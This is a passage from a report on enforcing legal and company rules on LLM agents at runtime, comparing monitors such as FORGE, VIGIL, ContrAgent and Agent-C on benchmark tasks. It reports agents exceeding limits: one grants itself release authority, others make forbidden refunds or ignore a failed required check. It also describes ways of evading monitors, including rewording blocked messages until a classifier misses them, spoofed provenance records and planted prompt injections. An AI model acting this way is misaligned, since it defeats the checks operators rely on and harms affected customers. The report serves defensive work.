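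Timing is another reason to use a direct call. ContrAgent checks for unmet duties when a session ends, but Alice's conversation lasts ten minutes and her erasure request may take days. The ticket seller's enforcer therefore has to be a separate service that keeps running between conversations and also receives events from the website and the customer database.

### Who decides what an email is for

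The consent rule depends on the word `marketing` in the event, which no email tool supplies by itself. The company has three ways to obtain it:

| Source of the purpose | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The company assigns one purpose to each tool | The agent puts an offer into a message it sends with the service tool |
| The agent states the purpose in the call | The agent states the wrong purpose, by mistake or because a text it has read misled it |
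| A classifier infers the purpose from the text | The classifier misreads the text |

C-Trace relies mainly on purposes assigned to tools. `notify_customer` serves support, `send_marketing_email` serves marketing, and the monitor adds any purpose that the customer's request names. If the agent adds an unprompted offer to a support message, the message would apparently still be labeled "support". The ticket seller can reduce this risk by treating an email as marketing if any of the three sources indicates that it is. This catches more offers but also blocks more service messages.

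Other parts of the translation are easier, though mistakes in them can be just as serious. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) used keywords in tools' names to sort them into classes such as payments and deletions. The method exactly matched human labels for 47 of 54 names. An earlier version classed some read-only tools as approvals. An enforcer with that fault could treat a harmless lookup as permission for whatever action followed. A company with twenty tools can avoid the problem by having a person classify each one.

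One call may also represent many events. If the agent adds "everyone who bought a ticket last spring" to the newsletter, the instrumentation has to report an event for each customer, all with the same timestamp. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, warn that a monitor which receives such events one after another may place them at different times and so distort every time limit. Their system, built around a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations, first applies each call to a copy of the stored data and checks the result before changing the original. The ticket seller could do the same to find out whom a bulk change would affect.

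Consent must not come from the conversation. C-Trace accepts it only from the application's record of opt-ins, even if a customer writes that she agreed to marketing yesterday. The evacuation study shows why the agent must not be able to write to such a record. Its agent had access to the tools for granting release authority, granted itself that authority, and then released a patient's record. The researchers fixed this by recording who performed each action and ignoring authority that the agent had issued itself.

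C-Trace's consent formula has a different gap. As printed, it ignores withdrawals of consent, so it would have let the recommendations reach Alice. The formula should use SINCE instead of ONCE.

### An invented example of labelling errors

Suppose the agent writes 10,000 emails in a month. Of these, 9,000 are service messages to people who have not consented to marketing. The other 1,000 are marketing, and 400 of them are addressed to people who have not consented. The classifier misses 5% of marketing emails and wrongly labels 2% of service messages as marketing. The enforcer itself works perfectly.

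| Emails | Number | Labelled marketing | Labelled service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, no marketing consent | 9,000 | 180, wrongly blocked | 8,820, sent |
| Marketing, with consent | 600 | 570, sent | 30, sent |
| Marketing, without consent | 400 | 380, blocked | 20, sent unlawfully |

The enforcer is sound throughout, because the trace it receives contains 20 service messages where customers received 20 unlawful advertisements.

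The 2% error rate does more visible damage than the 5% rate because it applies to far more emails. Almost a third of the 560 blocked messages are lawful, and some may contain refund dates or changes of venue. Making the classifier stricter would let fewer unlawful emails through but block more lawful ones. If it missed only 1% of marketing but wrongly flagged 6% of service messages, it would block 540 lawful emails and let 4 unlawful ones through.

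The company gains more by sending fewer messages to the classifier. If 8,000 of the service messages used fixed templates approved by a lawyer, with blanks only for details such as dates and amounts, the classifier would check only the remaining 1,000. At the same error rate, it would wrongly block 20 of them. The rate would probably rise, though, because the messages that don't fit a template are the unusual ones.

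Another option is to keep guesses separate from facts. The evacuation system uses four verdicts instead of two: satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. The "presumably" verdicts rest on a fallible reading of text. The operator chooses whether the system blocks presumed violations or sends them to a person. For the ticket seller, human review could mean reading a manageable 560 emails a month.

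Kahani and colleagues measured a related weakness in C-Trace, which uses a program to find personal data in messages and tool calls. They randomly hid some of the program's findings from the monitor. The monitor missed 5% of the shopping agent's consent violations when 10% of the findings were hidden, and 38% when half were hidden. The consent rule applies only to calls in which the program has found personal data, so it doesn't apply if the program overlooks an address. The monitor still caught every violation of the rule against undeclared purposes, which doesn't use those findings. The ticket seller's consent rule doesn't need to detect an address, because every email uses one. In general, a rule should depend on as few inferred labels as possible.

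### Personal data in the model's context

The tags of the 2023 web system cannot track personal data through a language model, because any part of the model's context may influence any word of its output. The context contains the model's instructions, the conversation and the results of earlier tool calls.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, FORGE, that keeps a graph of events. An arrow from one event to another means that the second may depend on the first. Whenever the model produces a message, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the history the model received. This cautious approach adds many dependencies that are not real, but it should miss none within the history FORGE records.

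A privacy rule based on such a graph can block too much. If the agent opens Bob's record by mistake while looking for Alice's order, everything it writes later in that conversation may depend on Bob's data. If the company has no legal ground for using Bob's data to serve Alice, the enforcer has to block even a message telling her only when her refund will arrive.

The opposite method looks for copied values. ContrAgent treats the target of an action as untrusted if its value appears in a tool's output and the user did not mention it. The ticket seller could search each outgoing text for Bob's name, address and order numbers. That would let Alice's refund message through, but it would miss data that the agent has used without copying. For example, if a customer's record mentions a wheelchair and the agent recommends only halls with step-free access, the agent has used health data even though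 the recommendation copies nothing from the record.

As a compromise, FORGE also supports rules that check the origin of particular arguments instead of the whole context. Such a rule might allow an email if the recipient's address came from the customer database, whatever else the agent has read. In the researchers' tests, an agent under these rules completed nearly twice as many ordinary tasks as under a policy that restricted everything it did after reading untrusted text. But checking the recipient's address doesn't show whose data influenced the email's text.

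Records of where a value came from are useful only if outsiders can't write them. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that allowed payments only to recipients who had already appeared in the account data. They then added one line to each recorded run that looked like an ordinary account entry and named the attacker. The payment now passed in 94% of the runs that the rule had flagged. A stricter rule, which accepted a value only from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made, stopped all of these attacks and blocked no more legitimate payments than the first rule. It would not help if an attacker controlled the database.

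For most companies, the practical solution is to keep data out of the context. If a new call to the model receives only Alice's name, the order number and the refund date, its output cannot depend on Bob's record. The company could write every newsletter this way, using only data that the customer has allowed for marketing. However, the model also loses useful parts of the conversation.

Erasure must also cover the agent's context. After the enforcer deletes Alice's telephone number from the database, the number may remain in the conversation and in any notes the agent keeps. C-Trace forbids later messages that disclose the identifiers of a person whose data the company has erased. Applied literally, that rule would probably also block the email confirming the erasure, since it contains her address. Deleting the old conversation and the notes is safer than relying on a filter to catch every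 repetition.

### Replanning after a block

An ordinary program that receives an error usually stops or follows a path its developers wrote, but an agent makes a new plan. Transparency does not cover this replanning because it concerns only traces without a violation. There is also no fixed trace to compare the result with, since what the agent does after a block depends on the block itself.

Enforcement remains sound as long as the enforcer checks each new attempt, but the operator loses any assurance that the agent will be useful. After the enforcer blocks an attempt, the agent might send the refund date without the offer, give up and leave Alice without an answer, or keep the offer and reword it until the classifier labels it as service.

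The third reaction changes the figures in the invented example. Suppose the agent rewords each blocked offer up to four times without removing it, and the classifier has an independent 5% chance of missing each version. The chance that at least one of the five versions gets through is

```
1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23
```

About 90 of the 400 unlawful emails would then reach customers, instead of 20. Real errors are not independent, so the true number could be higher or lower. But an agent that can retry without limit is in effect searching for the classifier's mistakes, even if it doesn't intend to evade the rule. The company should therefore limit retries. For instance, after a second block, the software could allow only template messages to that customer until a person reviews the case.

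Systems for agents differ in how they respond to a violation:

- *AgentSpec* can stop the agent, ask the user, perform a predefined action, or tell the model about the violation so that it can correct itself.
- ContrAgent can block the call, replace it with a safe alternative, or refer it to a person. It sends the agent a message with the rule, a short explanation and, where possible, the required next step.
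- Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe, intervenes while the model is still generating the call. It goes back to an earlier point and makes the rejected choice less likely, until the call complies or the retries run out. With commercial models that do not reveal their word probabilities, it has the model generate the whole call again.

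Explaining a rejection helps the agent find a lawful alternative, but it may also reveal what the classifier reacts to. Palumbo and colleagues limit the harm in one of their deployments by restricting what the model receives on its second attempt. The model gets its rejected answer and the reason for the rejection, but not the personal data it used to write the answer, so it can remove details but has no source for new ones.

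### Actions that produce no event

Palumbo and colleagues state two conditions for FORGE's guarantee: the monitor must intercept every relevant action before it takes effect, and the facts it receives must describe the system correctly. A script that bypasses the connected tools breaks the first condition. VIGIL has the same limit because it records tool calls but not what happens inside a script. The ticket seller can avoid most of this problem by not giving a customer-service agent any tool that runs code.

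Ordinary tools can also leave gaps. In the evacuation study, Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could place a patient's record in a forbidden location without passing the location check. The rule was correct, but nobody had connected these tools to it. The researchers then wrote a test that attempts a forbidden placement with every tool that can place a record, and fails unless the system refuses every attempt. The ticket seller should run a similar test on every tool that can contact a customer, and repeat it whenever it adds a tool.

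The agent's own reply is the easiest output to overlook. A reply in the chat window is not a tool call, so an enforcer connected only to the tools would let the agent recommend concerts there and could let it disclose another customer's data. C-Trace treats replies as events and checks them too. To block a reply, the software must wait for the complete text before showing any of it, so customers can't watch it appear word by word.

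### Policy languages for agents

Several new languages let developers write rules about what an agent did earlier. VIGIL has ready-made forms for common patterns: an action must never happen, may happen only after another, or must be followed by another. Another form forbids an action after one event until a second event occurs. The ticket seller could use it to forbid marketing to a customer who withdraws consent until that customer consents again. This form covers much of what SINCE does in MFOTL.

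A rule about past events also has to link the right ones. In an airline test of FORGE, the rule accepted a customer's confirmation from anywhere in the conversation that led to the action and did not tie it to a particular booking, so a "yes" to changing one flight might permit the cancellation of another. VIGIL prevents this with variables that require two events to share a value, such as a booking number. Agent-C can also query the company's stored data, for example to check that an order belongs to the customer who just logged in.

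To support such rules, Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event record contain twelve fields, including the time, the person or program that acted, the source of the data, an identifier for any approval, and the state of the system before and after. The list comes from security work and lacks two fields that data-protection rules need: the purpose and the person whose data the action uses.

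When several agents work together, each one's own history is too short. Suppose the ticket seller's chat agent passes notes to a second agent that writes newsletters. The second agent's history doesn't show that one of the notes came from a complaint about Bob's health. FORGE records the message between the agents as a dependency, so a rule can trace the note back to its source. It does this with Datalog, a database query language in which rules can refer to themselves:

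```
uses_health_data(e) if e is a health record
uses_health_data(e) if e depends on f and uses_health_data(f)
```

The second line applies repeatedly, through any number of messages and agents, which plain MFOTL cannot do. The evacuation study argues that no single MFOTL formula can express, for networks of every size, whether a record could reach a forbidden place through some chain of connections. Chains of dependencies raise the same difficulty.

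Rules that cover several agents must also specify how far a decision extends. In a FORGE trial with a system that studies drug side effects, approval to query a government database applied only to one session of one agent. That limit is sensible for permissions, but a withdrawal of consent has to apply across agents, so Alice's "no" to the chat agent must bind the newsletter agent at once.

| Language | Where data came from | Deadlines |
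|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | Links a value in one call to the same value in another | A number of events, or the end of the run |
| ContrAgent | Can test whether one agent reads data that another wrote | The agent's next action, or the end of the session |
| FORGE | Traces dependencies through any number of steps and agents | None built in |
| MFOTL | Links values between events, but not through chains of any length | Seconds, days or any other unit of time |

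For the ticket seller, FORGE and MFOTL complement each other. FORGE can trace a newsletter back to a health complaint, but it has no operator for "within 30 days". Palumbo and colleagues suggest adding operators like MFOTL's. Until then, a company could use a Datalog program to work out whose data a message may depend on, include the result in the event, and leave consent and deadlines to an MFOTL enforcer.

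## What experiments with AI agents and vehicles have shown

The GDPR trials enforced legal provisions on conventional web applications. In experiments with AI agents, the rules mostly come from company policies, product instructions or the researchers' own ideas about safety, and very little of the evidence concerns legislation. The main exception is automated driving, where researchers have translated traffic law into temporal logic and enforced it on driving software in simulators.

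### Traffic law on automated vehicles

Traffic law suits temporal logic because many of its rules concern things a car can measure, such as speed, distance and the colour of a traffic light. In 2020 Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues wrote rules for German motorways in metric temporal logic, which belongs to the same family as MFOTL, and checked recorded traffic against them. This was monitoring rather than enforcement, because the recorded cars' behaviour could no longer be changed.

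Sun, Poskitt and colleagues turned to enforcement in 2024 with REDriver. They expressed Chinese traffic laws in signal temporal logic, a logic for describing quantities that change continuously. A formula in this logic can have a numerical margin as well as being true or false. Under a 60 km/h limit, a planned top speed of 55 has a margin of 5, and one of 64 has a margin of −4. REDriver computes the margin for the driving software's planned path. When a violation is likely, it calculates which changes would raise the margin fastest and adjusts the path accordingly. In simulator tests with two versions of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, REDriver considerably improved compliance with the formalised laws and took little extra computing time.

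The ticket seller's enforcer cannot use this method directly. A car can drive slightly slower, but an email either reaches Alice or does not, and no formula measures how close an opera weekend is to being "similar" to a concert. Doing nothing is also a safe default for the ticket seller but not for a car, since stopping on a motorway can be dangerous and unlawful.

Two of REDriver's developers later worked on *AgentSpec*, which covers agents that run code and household robots as well as cars. Its driving rules combine a trigger, such as a red light, with a condition and a prescribed response. These rules prevented law-breaking in every driving scenario tested and added only milliseconds of delay. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did so in five of eight scenarios. The other tests used safety rules without a legal basis. AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions and every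 hazardous robot action in ten categories of task. With rules written by o1, about 96% of the robot actions AgentSpec flagged were hazardous, but it missed 29% of the hazardous ones.

### A supervisor for a game-playing agent

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues made an early attempt with deontic logic in 2021. Their "normative supervisor" monitored a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take. The agent played a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which it had a duty not to eat ghosts even though the game rewards doing so.

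Before each move, a theorem prover worked out which available moves complied with the duties, and the agent chose among those. If none complied, the supervisor selected the least serious violation. MFOTL enforcers have no equivalent of this last step, because a policy only divides traces into permitted and forbidden ones. The step would help a company whose legal duties conflict, although somebody would have to rank the violations first. The duties were invented for the game, so the experiment provides no evidence about legislation.

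### Customer-service agents and company policies

The experiments closest to the ticket seller's situation use τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a fictional retailer and airline. Each company has a written policy. Under the retailer's policy, for example, the agent must confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else and may refund an order only to the original payment method or an existing gift card.

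Kamath and colleagues translated these policies into formulas for Agent-C and ran 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. In the table, a completed task counts only if the agent also followed the policy:

| Agent and setting | Runs that followed the policy, without and with Agent-C | Tasks completed, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |
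| GPT-5, retail | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% → 100% | 17% → 36% |

The unrestricted agents performed much worse when the simulated customer tried to get something forbidden. In 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in four and carried out the harmful request in five. In one case it tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account instead of the original credit card, although its instructions prohibited this. With Agent-C, neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor GPT-5 carried out any harmful request.

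The 100% scores are not very surprising, because Agent-C releases a tool call only if the trace still satisfies the formulas, and Kamath and colleagues measured compliance by analysing the resulting traces. The scores confirm that the enforcer works, but not that the formulas match the policy. The refund formula seems not to match it, because it accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card" without checking that the card belongs to the customer. A thief could exploit this gap unless the refund tool itself rejects other people's cards.

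Some policies also require the customer to confirm an action. The researchers gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed` for recording these confirmations. The enforcer can check whether the agent reported a confirmation, but not whether the customer gave one.

The rise in completed tasks is the more informative result. An agent that breaks a rule early often ruins the task, for example by changing the wrong booking, whereas a blocked agent gets another chance. Palumbo and colleagues found a similar effect with FORGE on τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark. They ran every task four times with each of three models:

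| Model and setting | Average success, without and with FORGE | Success in all four attempts, without and with FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 79% → 86% | 64% → 72% |
| GPT-5.2, airline | 63% → 78% | 34% → 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, airline | 83% → 81% | 76% → 68% |
| All three, retail | 86% → 87% | 72% → 75% |

The second measure matters to an operator because each customer needs the agent to work on the first attempt. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.2, while Gemini did slightly worse with enforcement. The benchmark counts completed tasks as successes, so these figures do not count policy violations.

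In the FORGE trial on drug side effects, agents given only instructions queried the government database 40 times without approval in 15 runs. With FORGE, they made no unapproved queries. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. FORGE increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds, mainly because blocked agents had to request approval and try again.

### The cost of refusing too much

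Enforcement sometimes made the agent less useful. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails, web pages and other text that the agent reads. The comparison agent, based on GPT-4o, already had a simple defence that repeated the user's request after each tool result. FORGE's rules about the origin of data reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but also reduced task completion in runs without attacks from 84% to 63%. A stricter rule, which blocked important actions after the agent had read any untrusted text, reduced completion to 33%.

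Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with simpler ways of imposing rules. Their benchmark, SOPBench, contains operating procedures for seven services, including a bank, a library and a hotel. Some tasks are permitted under the procedures and others are forbidden. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
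| No rules | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second model judges each action | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The first row is a weak baseline, because nobody had told that agent the rules. ContrAgent blocked only slightly more forbidden tasks than an agent instructed to follow the rules, but it completed many more of the permitted ones. The difference in permitted tasks completed grew with the length of the procedure. With one or two rules, the instructed agent completed 87% of permitted tasks, but with ten or more it completed 18%. ContrAgent completed at least 77% at every length. This is encouraging for legal duties, which tend to have many conditions and exceptions.

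ContrAgent's blocking also depended less on the quality of the agent than written instructions did. With a weaker Gemini model, written instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. But the agent completed only 68% of the permitted tasks under ContrAgent, since enforcement cannot make an agent more capable. Two of the three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, which publishes the software from which they developed ContrAgent, so an independent test would be valuable.

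### When every successful run breaks a rule

Xiao and colleagues also used ContrAgent to monitor 4,464 recorded τ²-bench runs and measure how often agents both completed a task and followed the procedure. Depending on the setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, but it broke a rule at least once on every one of those tasks.

Nearly all of this failure came from breaking one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude broke it in between 97% and 99% of its successful runs. Without that rule, the share of tasks that Claude completed four times without a violation rose to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three settings.

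A single compliance rate can therefore mix trivial procedural breaches with serious ones. If the ticket seller's monitor found a violation in 98% of conversations, the company would need to know whether the agent had sent unlawful marketing or had only done two steps in the wrong order. The company should count violations of each legal duty separately.

### Rules that models extract from documents

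The customer-service experiments began with policies that a company could state fairly precisely. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a system that starts with longer documents, including the EU AI Act and corporate handbooks. GPT-4o extracts individual policies, translates them into temporal logic and then splits or rewrites vague rules. Human experts may correct the result.

Unlike an MFOTL enforcer, ShieldAgent gives each rule a weight that it learns from data. It estimates how well the rules would be satisfied with and without the proposed action, and allows the action if

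```
P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε
```

where ε is a threshold that the operator sets. Suppose an action breaks one rule with a weight of 0.5 and affects no other rule. Under ShieldAgent's formula, the two probabilities are about 0.38 and 0.62, so the difference is −0.24. With ε at 0 the system blocks the action. With ε at −0.3 it allows the action, despite the violation. Weights help when some of the extracted rules are wrong, but they are unsuitable for a legal prohibition that the operator may not trade against anything else.

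On recorded web-agent runs, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the violated rules and had a false-positive rate of 4.8%. Chen and colleagues collected the runs by attacking agents in six web environments. The results therefore measure how well the system detects unsafe behaviour on websites, and provide little evidence about compliance with particular articles of the AI Act.

VIGIL takes its rules from "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that software vendors publish for agents. Li and colleagues tested it on 152 recorded or replayed runs, of which 72 broke a rule in the relevant skill. All the systems in the table had to find those violations:

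| System | Violations found, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 compliant runs |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| A language model that judges the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which permits or forbids individual tool calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Many of these violations involved the order of actions or a value passed from one step to another, which is why tools that examine one call at a time missed so many. VIGIL's own errors had different causes. In one case, it missed a script that created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check, because both steps took place inside the script and produced no events. One false alarm involved a rule that applied only to bulk changes to a calendar. The model that translated the rule dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

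That mistake would matter more in a legal setting. VIGIL has a language model translate the rules using the vocabulary of each recorded run, so two runs could receive different versions of the same duty. A company that wants a lawyer's approval should have the rules translated once, and the translation checked and stored. This would also save time, since translation takes about four of VIGIL's 4.4 seconds per run. Because the test used recorded runs, it does not show whether agents could still complete their tasks if VIGIL blocked an action.

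### Defence duties and chains of connections

The evacuation study by Kekatos and colleagues comes closer to binding duties than most of these experiments. The researchers modelled their rules on classification policy and the legal protection of medical transport. For example, an aircraft flying under a protective medical marking may not carry ammunition across the front line. The researchers wrote their own versions of these duties and chose values such as time limits themselves.

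Each rule could depend on place, time or the meaning of a text. Checking any one of these alone let seven of nine attacks succeed, and checking the best pair let three succeed. Checking all three stopped every attack and blocked none of nine harmless runs. The researchers had designed the attacks around their own rules, which favours their system, and with only nine cases the true failure rate could still be as high as 30%. The system also missed no attack in 400 randomly varied scenarios for each of two military settings.

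The random scenarios also revealed an error that the hand-written ones had missed. Before the researchers corrected it, the system refused all 33 harmless runs in which an agent had proper authority to open a data connection. One part of the software recorded that authority under the partner organisation's name, while another looked for it under the network's name. Operators should test lawful cases as thoroughly as unlawful ones, because a mismatch like this would block every customer affected by the rule.

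In a larger simulation, a planner handled 400 evacuations. It was a fixed program that did not know the rules. Enforcement reduced its violations from 77% of cases to none, but also reduced delivery of the patient's record from 100% to 85%. In all 60 cases where the record was not delivered, no facility that could lawfully receive it was reachable. A separate test with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, had only 12 runs per condition. When attackers planted instructions, the model reached a forbidden state in six runs without enforcement and in none with it.

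Kekatos and colleagues' argument about the limits of MFOTL concerns a rule that forbids any situation in which a patient's record *could* reach an unauthorised network through open connections, even if the record has not moved yet. A formula can easily describe one or two connections:

```
One:  link(x, y)
Two:  EXISTS a. link(x, a) AND link(a, y)
```

A longer chain needs a longer formula, so any single formula can follow chains only up to a fixed length, and a larger network may contain longer chains. MFOTL's temporal operators do not remove this limit, because they compare different moments and do not follow connections that exist at the same moment. Recursive languages such as Datalog do not have this limit.

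The ticket seller would face this problem if it wanted to ensure that Alice's data could not reach an unapproved company through any chain of subcontractors. The practical effect is limited, because a company that knows it will never have more than 20 subcontractors can write a formula long enough to cover them all. Kekatos and colleagues accept that such a formula exists when the network's size is known, although somebody has to maintain it as the network grows.

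The study also includes a small civilian test with an agent that handles data under the GDPR. Across five attacks and five harmless runs, the full system stopped every attack and blocked no harmless runs. One of the rules requires at least one copy of the data to remain in an approved store, which resembles a company's storage policy more than the text of any GDPR article.

### Which results are comparable

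Most of these figures cannot be ranked because their baselines differ. In tests of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, for example, attacks succeeded in 25% of runs without any defence and 1.7% with FORGE, while the ContrAgent test reported 48% without any defence and 11% with ContrAgent. The ContrAgent test also replayed old runs and used the benchmark's own information about which recipients were legitimate, which a company would not normally have, so the results do not show which system is better.

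Comparing systems within one experiment is more useful than comparing results across experiments. Kamath and colleagues, who developed Agent-C, tested it and AgentSpec with the same policies and the same Qwen3-32B agent. On retail tasks, the agent followed the policy in 84% of runs and completed 37% of tasks with AgentSpec; with Agent-C, it followed the policy in every run and completed 53% of tasks. On airline tasks, it completed slightly more with AgentSpec than with Agent-C, 39% against 36%, but followed the policy in only 79% of the AgentSpec runs. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for both systems, and AgentSpec's own developers might have written better ones for theirs.

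The delays differ in what they measure as well as in size:

| System | Rules tested | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Researchers' safety rules; traffic law in the driving scenarios | Milliseconds |
| ShieldAgent | Rules extracted from legislation and company policies | 58% less inference time, apparently compared with other guardrails |
| Agent-C | Policies of fictional companies | 480 seconds per task instead of 333, with Qwen3-32B |
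| FORGE | Policies of fictional companies; researchers' security and access rules | Under 7% of task time on τ²-bench |
| VIGIL | Vendors' instructions for agents | 4.4 seconds per run, including translation |
| ContrAgent | Operating procedures of fictional services | 0.1 seconds per task |
| Evacuation study | Researchers' rules modelled on binding duties; a small GDPR test | About 5 microseconds per event, excluding the language model |

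For customer-service emails, most of these delays would be acceptable. Agent-C's is the largest, because it intervenes while the model is generating a call.

### Legal questions that the experiments left out

The evidence on language-model agents and actual legal duties comes mainly from C-Trace's tests of data-protection rules on a shopping agent and the ten GDPR runs in the evacuation study. Both measure whether software follows a chosen formula, but not whether a court would accept that formula as a reading of the law.

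The benchmarks also allow only one right answer per case. None of these agent experiments included a disputed term such as "similar products", which two lawyers might interpret differently. In a fair test, lawyers would label such cases independently, and researchers would then measure how often the enforcer blocked actions that some or all of the lawyers considered lawful.

The researchers also did not change a rule during a test. In practice, a court ruling may change a rule while the enforcer is tracking hundreds of unfinished duties. If the ticket seller shortens its erasure period from 30 days to three, it has to decide how to handle a request that is already ten days old, which the new formula would immediately treat as overdue.

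Most of the tests lasted seconds or minutes, too short to show whether an enforcer keeps working through software updates, lost records and restarts during a 30-day deadline, or whether employees begin to bypass it. The tests also used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind those available in late 2026. Newer models may break fewer rules by accident, but they may also be better at finding a way around a block.

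### Controls available from vendors in 2026

By 2026 an operator could buy or download several parts of such a system. Li and colleagues cite NVIDIA's OpenShell and a control standard announced by Microsoft as examples of products that restrict an agent's access to files, passwords, processes and networks. The ticket seller could use such restrictions to ensure that its agent sends email only through the tool that the enforcer controls, but it could not use them to check whether Alice had consented.

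Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing rules about which users or programs may perform which actions on which resources. Li and colleagues note that such languages evaluate one request at a time and do not cover the order of earlier actions. The company could store Alice's current consent as a fact for a Cedar rule to check, but it would need another program to keep that fact up to date and to carry out erasures before their deadline. Sponsio Labs' open-source software is closer to the enforcers in the experiments because it checks rules about sequences of actions.

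The skills that vendors publish also contain rules, but operators cannot assume that agents follow them. Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills, with external programs replaced by harmless substitutes. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. In one, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if a program was missing or out of date. The agent's version check failed, but the agent continued.

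Some of the faults were in the skills themselves. An NVIDIA skill did not limit how often an agent could resubmit a failed job, so the agent kept requesting expensive computing time. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. A Cloudflare skill contained an example that broke the package's own rule about handling passwords and other secrets. A company that turns a vendor's instructions into formulas would have to resolve such conflicts first, as it would with two conflicting provisions of law.

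## What a passed check proves about the operator's legal position

Suppose the ticket seller's enforcer runs for a year without recording a violation. Alice then complains about an email, and a data-protection authority opens a case. The company can show that its trace satisfies its formulas, but the authority has to decide whether the company obeyed the law.

### From a satisfied formula to lawful conduct

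Four links connect these two claims, and no single person can vouch for all of them:

| Link | How it can fail | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula is faithful to the provision | The exception for existing customers also permits automated calls | A lawyer, until a court decides |
| The software reports every relevant action, and nothing that did not happen | An employee sends offers from a private mailbox | An engineer or an outside auditor |
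| The labels are correct | The classifier marks an advertisement as service | Reviewers who check a sample, with a margin of error |
| The formula reflects the law that applied on the day | A new judgment has changed the exception | Whoever follows judgments and legislation for the company |

A proof that the enforcer is sound does not support any of these links, because it concerns only the trace the enforcer receives. Even if all four links hold, they show compliance only with the provisions the company has written formulas for. For example, a company's consent checks could be correct for a year while its passwords were badly protected.

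The fourth link can fail in two ways. An amended provision normally applies from a fixed date, so the company has to judge each email by the formula that applied when the agent sent it. In October, the Council of the EU agreed a position on EU data law that also covers cyber reporting, so the 72-hour rule for data breaches could change. White notes an amendment on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes.

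When the CJEU interprets a provision, its interpretation normally applies from the date the provision took effect, so an email that passed last year's check may turn out to have been unlawful when it was sent.

A failed check doesn't prove a breach either. If the ticket seller's formula requires consent for all marketing, an email to an existing customer about similar concerts violates the formula but may be lawful. The ticket seller should record which of its formulas are stricter than the law. Otherwise an authority might read the seller's violation reports as admissions.

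### What the GDPR requires of the operator

Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the company must be able to demonstrate that it follows the data-protection principles. Article 24 adds that it must take appropriate technical and organisational measures, and review them when necessary. An enforcer with documented formulas helps the company meet both requirements, since the company can explain which rule applied to each email. A company that had only written "obey the GDPR" in its agent's prompt would have much less evidence to present.

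Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection "by design", starting when the company decides how it will process the data. An enforcer could be one of the measures a company uses to comply, but it isn't required, because the article lets the company take account of cost, risk and the state of the art. An enforcer would not satisfy the article by itself, since the duty also covers earlier choices, such as whether the agent needs customers' dates of birth at all.

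Article 22 protects people from decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state a view and contest the decision. If the agent cancels Alice's four tickets because she looks like a tout, the cancellation ends a contract and therefore has a legal effect. An enforcer can block cancellations until an employee has recorded a decision, although a hurried click on "approve" would probably not count as real human involvement.

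The enforcer's own actions can raise the same question. For example, it might refuse to erase Alice's booking because the item is on the retention list, without anyone having considered her case.

Neither the GDPR nor the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI systems, gives a satisfied formula any special status. The AI Act does, however, presume that a high-risk system meets the relevant requirements if it conforms to harmonised technical standards (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management for AI system providers. The GDPR has a weaker provision that lets a company use approved codes of conduct and certificates as part of its evidence of compliance. A formalised version of Article 7 or 17 with similar approval would help the ticket seller far more than one its own lawyer had signed.

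### AI Act duties in December 2026

The AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer". Most of the duties on human oversight and logs apply only to deployers of high-risk systems, and legislators have postponed them. The amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, the main duties start as follows:

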